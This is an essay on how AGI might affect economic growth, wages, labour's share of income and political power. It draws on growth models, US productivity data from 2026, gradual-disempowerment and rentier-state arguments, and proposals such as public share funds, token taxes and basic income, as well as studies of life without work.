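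In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, by an amount that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, if a doubling of technology makes further progress four times as hard, computing power that grows by 20% a year gives output growth of 30%. Growth never explodes, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate regardless of the rest of the economy. It can explode in Jones and Tonetti's model, where new ideas improve the machines that help to produce more ideas.

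### Jobs that people keep on purpose

Restrepo also disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about whether unautomated work must hold growth back. In their model, every task is essential. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. He suggests energy, logistics and science as examples of bottleneck work, and hospitality, crafts and literature as examples of supplementary work.

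The distinction affects how much growth a country would give up by keeping people in government. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, so reserving it for human judges would not prevent growth. However, he lists decision-making and policing as bottlenecks. If every new factory needed a permit from a human official, and the number of officials stayed the same, the permit office would be a bottleneck, as construction is for the house builder. A country that wanted both human control and very fast growth would have to let officials approve general rules or large batches of projects, with less attention to each project.

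Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Reserving the jobs has the same effect on pay as machines being unable to do them. Slowing automation can also benefit workers, but the economy then loses a growing share of its potential output.

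People might want a human judge because they can hold one responsible. That is a reason about legitimacy, so "nostalgic" is a slightly unfair word for the job. But a country needs only a limited number of judges, and those jobs couldn't by themselves keep tens of millions of other workers scarce.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the pace of organisations

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or at most about 1% in total. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and got 0.7 points a year, which would come to about 7%. (Jones and Tonetti report both figures, which refer to total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and more equipment don't explain.)

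Acemoglu's estimate is now dated. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and this has grown so quickly since 2024 that a forecast based on what AI could do then would have missed most of the progress. The estimate could still prove right, because eight of its ten years are still to come and better models raise productivity only when organisations use them well.

Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

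A clinical trial would be a weak link even if machines could do all the work involved. A more intelligent machine might design a better trial, but it couldn't make the side effects of five years' treatment appear in a week. AGI alone would therefore not be enough for the fastest forecasts to come true, because they assume that machines take over a task as soon as they can do it more cheaply.

But Kapoor and his colleagues treat the delay as something that could be shortened. They want researchers to ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. In the house builder's formula, this means raising *B* by reforming the permit office, with or without machines. If *A* is already 100, doubling *B* nearly doubles output, while further improvements in *A* add at most 1%.

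### What the American data show

In the third quarter of 2026, output in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, while hours worked did not change, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That quarter alone resembles the start of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, in which growth begins at 4.2%. But over the whole year output rose by only 2.6%, which is closer to their slow scenario.

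| Change from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.4% |
| Hours worked | +0.2% |
| Hourly pay after inflation | +0.7% |

Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but only about equal to the 2.2% average since 1947. The faster growth began before ChatGPT was released.

The figures are also too imprecise to test the smaller forecasts. The bureau first estimated that output per hour grew 2.1% over the past year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicted.

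US workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

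Workers' share of business output has fallen, as Restrepo's model leads us to expect, but most of the fall came too early for AI to be the cause. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the share at 63.9% at the start of 2000. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest drop, from 53.7% to 52.7% in the two quarters to September, might be different. One percentage point in half a year is fast, but profits also rise quickly in ordinary booms.

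Hours and real wages both rose slightly, so there is no sign yet of a general collapse in work or pay. Particular groups could easily have lost out without it showing in the totals. If firms stopped hiring junior programmers while hospitals took on more nurses, total hours might not change. Young people in jobs that AI can do well are an obvious group to watch, because a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, and recruits usually get the routine tasks that can be automated first.

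Even much better data might not show which model is right, because the models give similar results for a long time before they diverge. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until shortly before they collapse. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Their fast scenario is easier to test, since it requires growth of more than 6% a year by 2030. If growth is still near 2% then, that scenario will be wrong, but machines might still eventually do every task.

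## What AGI would do to power, ownership and daily life

If Restrepo is right, workers could keep their wages after AGI while their share of income shrinks towards zero. They might live comfortably and still lose the power that their work gives them. Governments need taxpayers and companies need staff, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably content.

### Losing influence without a takeover

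In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this power bit by bit, even if no AI ever sets out to seize it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another, and organisations that refuse to switch fall behind their rivals.
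3. As organisations depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less income have less say in politics, for example, and a culture full of AI-made content may make handing over more decisions seem natural.
5. People eventually lack the means to reverse the change.

A hypothetical strike illustrates the third step. A government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from workers. If half of them stop work for a year, the government loses 30% of its revenue and has to negotiate. After AI has taken over most jobs, the government collects $200 billion a year, $10 billion of it from workers. The same strike now costs it 2.5% of its revenue, so it can afford to ignore the strikers, even though they still have the right to strike.

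People can lose control gradually, without anyone installing an AI planner. A city might let one program rank building applications, a second draft the budget and a third answer complaints, because each is faster than the staff. A few years later, the city's auditors start using AI too, since they can no longer read the budget in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such choices can each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The council still votes on everything, but it can't easily take a job back once the people who knew how to do it have left.

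People can depend on machines without being ruled by them. Few people could run a power station, for example, but voters can change the law on who runs it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of regaining it.

Gradual delegation bypasses premise 4 of the threshold claim (that whatever can do the job as well as people may take over the decision), because nobody ever considers whether the machines may govern. It could also happen before AGI, since systems well short of AGI could do the city's three jobs. But people probably wouldn't lose their bargaining power without something close to Replacement AI, because while any essential task still requires people, those who do it can halt the economy. A union of electricians might therefore be more powerful in a mostly automated economy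 than it is today.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A state that lives on taxes gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A "rentier state", which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from building them. Drago and Laine expect AGI to give governments and companies the incentives of a rentier state.

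They think the effect would be stronger with AGI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. AGI might remove both restraints.

Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people, however. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people after AGI, because a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less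 to fear.

Some uses of the comparison are careless. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is wrong for both.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to harm democracy. In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. They accepted that this might be true before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 oil wealth had clearly made it harder for countries to become democracies. They explain that foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to capture it.

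If Andersen and Ross are right, the comparison fits some countries better than others. A government becomes independent of its citizens when it receives the AI money. That could happen in the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. Elsewhere, a government might lose tax revenue from workers without gaining much from AI, which would leave it poor instead of independent.

The dispute is also mostly about whether autocracies become democratic, while citizens of rich countries want to know whether a democracy would decay. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had honest officials and a free press before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But oil supplies only about 30% of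 the state's revenue, so Norway still depends heavily on people who work, and no democracy has yet had citizens whose work brought in almost nothing.

Pensioners may be the nearest thing to a test of whether votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes can protect such people, though the protection may be weaker than it looks, because pensioners have children who work and today's workers expect to retire themselves.

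### Whether rival AIs would keep power spread out

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) worries more about who would control the machines than about machines ruling people. In an extreme scenario that he considers unlikely, governments in need of growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI.

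The scenario depends on a few companies staying far ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the industry is likely to become less competitive because the cost of building AI favours large technology firms. The legal scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They reject the comparison with railways, where high fixed costs keep rivals out, and with social media, where the network with the most users attracts still more. They argue that companies now compete to build the best virtual environments for their models to practise in, rather than to collect the most training data.

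Competition would help customers. If one company refused to serve a country, another could take its place, and a citizens' group could hire one company's AI to check another's. But competition wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power, because companies that need no staff have little reason to please job applicants, however many companies there are. Competition also drives the second step of the disempowerment argument, since it penalises firms that keep human workers.

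Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thinks a few people gaining most of the power is far more likely than everyone losing it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would still own the companies and data centres after wages disappeared, so they would receive the income. If AIs somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have strong reasons to co-operate, and honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend).

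Davidson's objection is strong against the idea that *everyone* would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. In an economy without jobs, someone who lives on dividends would have no other income if a government cancelled her shares, because she couldn't earn a wage instead.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to an AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably pursued their aims could give them more effective control over events. This is a fair point about results, but citizens would still need the power to dismiss the AI.

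### Votes and resistance

Citizens might keep that power by voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects political remedies to work because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), however, argues that people could keep the right to vote while real power moves to automated processes that don't need them.

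The British monarchy is an old example of formal power without real power. The tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what to tax or how to spend the money. Parliament had to fight a civil war against one king and overthrow another to take that power, which suggests that people with power usually notice when they are losing it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about voting. It argues that democracies have always coexisted with great inequality of wealth and influence, so it is "delusional" to expect them to restrain AI companies. This goes too far, because the same democracies introduced pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance. Carvalho thinks they did so to prevent socialist revolutions, which would mean that votes worked best when voters could also threaten revolution.

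In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as lower incomes reducing political influence, but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protests, boycotts and new laws. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

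Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would lose power gradually and without protest, but it doesn't establish that resistance would succeed. If the argument about bargaining power is right, a general strike would be most effective while employers still need workers, but people may not feel much need to strike until later. Korinek and Suh's model has the same timing problem, because wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

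### Shares, taxes and a basic income

People whose work no longer gives them bargaining power might instead own part of what replaces it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that wages in twelve industrial economies would rise if labour's share of output fell, because the growth in output would more than make up for the smaller share. But it warns that a smaller labour share could endanger democracy if workers own little of the capital.

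A public fund that holds shares in AI companies could spread ownership. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something similar in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large American companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. He calculated that each adult might receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. A country without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does. Such a fund pays out only as long as companies and foreign courts honour its rights as a shareholder, and a small stake gives it little control over what the AI does.

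A government could also tax computing or AI revenue. A "token tax" would charge for tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to Axios in 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government. Such a tax would raise little at first and more as AI took over more of the economy. If AI companies took in $200 billion a year in the United States, it would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per resident. At $10 trillion a year, it would raise roughly $900 per resident.

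*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass such a tax early, before they stop caring about citizens who no longer fund them. The urgency makes sense if incentives do change in this way. But the tax itself would make governments depend on AI companies for money, much as oil states depend on oil revenue. A law that sent the revenue straight to citizens would reduce this problem, because governments would still have to ask them for money to spend.

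A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. One of the other two schemes, or ordinary taxes, would have to fund it. Giving $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. The 3% tax on $10 trillion of AI revenue would cover less than a tenth of that.

| Scheme | What people get | What has to stay true |
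|---|---|---|
| Public fund with shares | Dividends and perhaps some votes as shareholders | Companies and courts honour the shares |
| Tax on AI revenue or computing | Public services or cash | The government can collect from AI companies and wants to |
| Basic income | A regular payment | Each new government keeps paying |

A government can cut a payment even when nearly every voter receives it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, to help fill a budget gap. Carvalho fears that after AGI the elite would have no incentive to support a basic income at all. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed AI to fund one could fall behind countries that didn't, so governments might have to agree on a minimum tax.

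All three schemes work best if the public already has some control over the government and the government has some control over the AI companies. They can help preserve a balance of power, but they would be hard to introduce once that balance was lost.

### What abundance can't supply

Some writers hope that AGI would make such questions unimportant by producing plenty of everything. Fresco's resource-based economy would have no money. AGI might well make food, clothing and medicine very cheap, but beachfront in Naples and the hours in a day would still be limited.

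The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends partly on other people not having them. A quiet house alone on a small lake is one, because nine more houses would spoil it.

Ten households want to rent the same house on a lake, and each would spend up to a quarter of its income on it. The richest household earns $120,000 a year and the second richest earns $110,000. The second richest stops bidding at $27,500 a year, so the richest gets the house for slightly more than that. If AGI then makes every household's income ten times higher, they can all buy ten times as much furniture, but the second richest will now bid up to $275,000 for the house, and the richest will still get it.

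Equal incomes wouldn't solve the problem either. If all ten households had $500,000, each would bid up to $125,000, so the price could no longer be used to choose between them. They would have to use a lottery or a queue, or take turns, with each household getting about five weeks a year. Even if an AGI drew up a perfect timetable, the households would still disagree about who should get July.

Attention is limited in the same way. If each of a town's 1,000 residents writes a novel with AI's help and reads ten of their neighbours' novels a year, the average novel gets ten readers a year, however good the novels become. Status is even harder to expand, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. As other goods become cheap, people may compete harder for goods that remain scarce, so the rules for sharing them out could matter more after AGI than before.

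### Life without a job

Money may not replace everything that people get from work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs:

| Main motive | Share of workers | Typical share of salary needed to leave the job |
|---|---|---|
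| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 80% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | Slightly more than pay-motivated workers |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | 60% |

Most people would leave their job if a guaranteed income replaced their full salary, but 20% would stay even if it paid 120% of their salary. Rich and poor workers were about equally likely to stay. Few status-seekers would stay, but 55% of them planned to start a business or find other formal work. Among those motivated by pay, 79% would choose leisure or travel.

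These answers concern an imaginary offer, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Real windfalls have had modest effects on work. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, so a winner of $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 less a year. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

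Trials of guaranteed income have had similar results. In one of the largest American trials, which Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and used much of the time for leisure. But they knew the payments would end, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

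The trials and the lottery studies show what people do when they have more money and can still work. After AGI, many people might have the money but be unable to find work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied a closer case in a refugee camp in Bangladesh. They gave some Rohingya refugees paid work, gave others the same amount of cash without work, and compared both with a third group. The work improved people's mental well-being considerably more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. However, refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the result probably overstates what a job would add for someone with friends, a garden and hobbies.

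Retirement is a more common way to have an income without a job, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) found that retiring improved Americans' health and life satisfaction. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age when many stop work and first claim a state pension. Retired people have also usually expected to stop working and feel they have earned it, unlike a 35-year-old translator whose profession has just disappeared.

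None of these groups lived in a society where most people had stopped working, and that could make a large difference. The economist Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad when more of those around them were out of work too. If much of the pain of unemployment comes from comparison with people who have jobs, it might fade once jobs became rare. People would still lose the daily routine and company that work provides, and would have to find these elsewhere.

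Some kinds of purpose would survive AGI better than others. People still enjoy playing chess decades after computers overtook them, because the pleasure comes from improving and from beating a friend. A nurse who values her job because patients need her could lose that purpose if a machine can look after them better. In Jacobs's survey, 57% of the workers who most valued purpose said they would turn to volunteering or caring for others, but this would satisfy them only if somebody still needed their help.
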